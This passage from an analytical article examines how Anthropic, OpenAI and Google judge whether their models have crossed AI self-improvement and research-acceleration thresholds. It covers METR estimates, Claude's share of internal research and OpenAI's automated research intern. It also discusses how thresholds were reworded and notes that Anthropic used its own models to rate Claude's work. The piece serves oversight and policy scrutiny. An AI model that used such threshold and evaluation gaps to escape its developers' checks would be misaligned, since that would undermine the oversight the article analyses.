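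The blogger thezvi rejected the negative finding in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. METR's estimate concerned an internal system called Model 4, and Mythos 5.2 is a variant of the earlier Model 3, but he considers the two reasonably close. He concluded that Anthropic could not confidently deny that internal use of Mythos 5.2 met the threshold. This is a strong objection to a confident denial, but Anthropic had called its assessment uncertain. A finding about Mythos 5.2 alone is difficult to make because it would have to separate that model's contribution to the pace of research from that of every other model the staff use.

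Anthropic relies on expectations because much of the evidence comes from "lagging indicators". By the time faster progress appears in benchmark scores, the research behind it is finished. Relying on expectations avoids the delay that a sustained-effect rule would cause. But without a published forecast, outsiders can't tell what result would show the declaration was wrong.

### OpenAI and Google

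OpenAI's findings are easier to compare because its definition of High in self-improvement has not changed since April 2025. The company placed o3 and o4-mini below that level, and did the same for GPT-5 in August 2025 and later for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol. Google reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its critical levels for AI research.

The companies based these negative findings on different definitions of dangerous research ability. If METR's estimate for Anthropic applied to OpenAI, a pace of 1.9 times the old rate would be far below the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical definition. At Google, the same pace might well count as AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and so meet its acceleration level.

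### Why automated work can coexist with a negative finding

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did the work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so mistakes in how they rate it could affect the whole series.

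The figure is well short of the first route to the threshold, which requires a model to replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers. It is also compatible with a pace below double. Suppose the 26% represents a share of working time, Claude does that work instantly, and the remaining 74% proceeds at its old speed. The greatest possible speed-up is then

1 / 0.74 = 1.35

To double the pace, Claude would also have to help people do the remaining work about 1.5 times as fast (0.74 / 0.5 = 1.48). That is quite plausible, so the 26% figure is compatible with a doubling but does not establish one. If Claude mostly led extra experiments that nobody would otherwise have run, its share of the work could grow without speeding up progress much.

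Productivity is also only loosely connected to research progress. According to The Indian Express, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Even if these informal estimates are right, experiments still need computing power, so a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may spend longer waiting for results.

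Such figures would contradict a negative finding if Claude could lead nearly all the work at a competitive cost, or if the measured pace were clearly more than double and automation explained much of the increase. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months already gives Anthropic reason to expect further acceleration, so after September it would have been hard to base a negative finding only on what current models had achieved.

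OpenAI's claim is harder to reconcile with its ratings. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The fact that people still direct the work and set the priorities can't explain why the intern is below High, because the mid-career engineer in OpenAI's definition of High is an assistant who also works under direction.

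A better explanation is that the intern isn't reliable enough. Help Net Security reported that humans still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours that the intern worked on. If that share became small and every researcher could use the system, OpenAI would struggle to defend a rating below High. OpenAI could clarify its current position by stating how often a mid-career engineer would need similar help.

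### What took the place of written rules

None of the three companies' frameworks has a written rule requiring a model to cross a threshold repeatedly in tests, or setting out when to withdraw a declaration because a successor scores lower. OpenAI's requirement of a sustained speed-up concerns the pace of research. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that the company's framework does allow it to relax safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without comparable protection. OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the competitor, and judge that the overall risk does not rise meaningfully. The rule changes OpenAI's duties without changing its finding about the model's capability.

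No company has declared one of these AI research thresholds reached and then withdrawn the declaration. The closest case is in an older category, where OpenAI rated o3-mini medium and then GPT-4.5 low, with no practical effect. In November, Anthropic went from making no declaration to making one, so that wasn't a reversal either. That declaration rests on a forecast, so Anthropic may have to consider withdrawing it if the expected acceleration doesn't happen.

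Changes in the evidence Anthropic relied on and in the wording of its threshold partly took the place of consistency rules. When the automated tests could no longer rule out AI R&D-4, Anthropic gave more weight to its staff's opinions. Two weeks after publishing the sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, it replaced the threshold. It therefore never had to declare that a model could automate an entry-level researcher's work, or explain how it would treat a later model that scored lower.

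A mechanical rule might have given a worse result. If Anthropic had required a declaration after two consecutive crossings of the 0.6 line, it would have declared AI R&D-4 reached with Opus 4.6. That declaration would probably have been false, because most of the staff Anthropic surveyed thought the model couldn't do the job. A rule that gave a model provisional status until Anthropic could clearly rule out the threshold would have fitted the evidence better. It would hardly have changed the safeguards, since Anthropic had already met both duties, but the provisional status would have formally recorded the doubt.

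thezvi describes the present method less kindly: Anthropic gathers data, finds the new model moderately better than the old one, and then decides by feel whether it has crossed a threshold. He adds that most of the resulting decisions are good. In Anthropic's favour, it invited METR to examine its least convenient claim, and it declared its own threshold met within a week of METR's report. But it has not published a finding for its later models under the entry-level wording. Claude's share of the research it led rose from under 1% to 26% in the six months after that wording disappeared, which is when such a finding would have been most informative.
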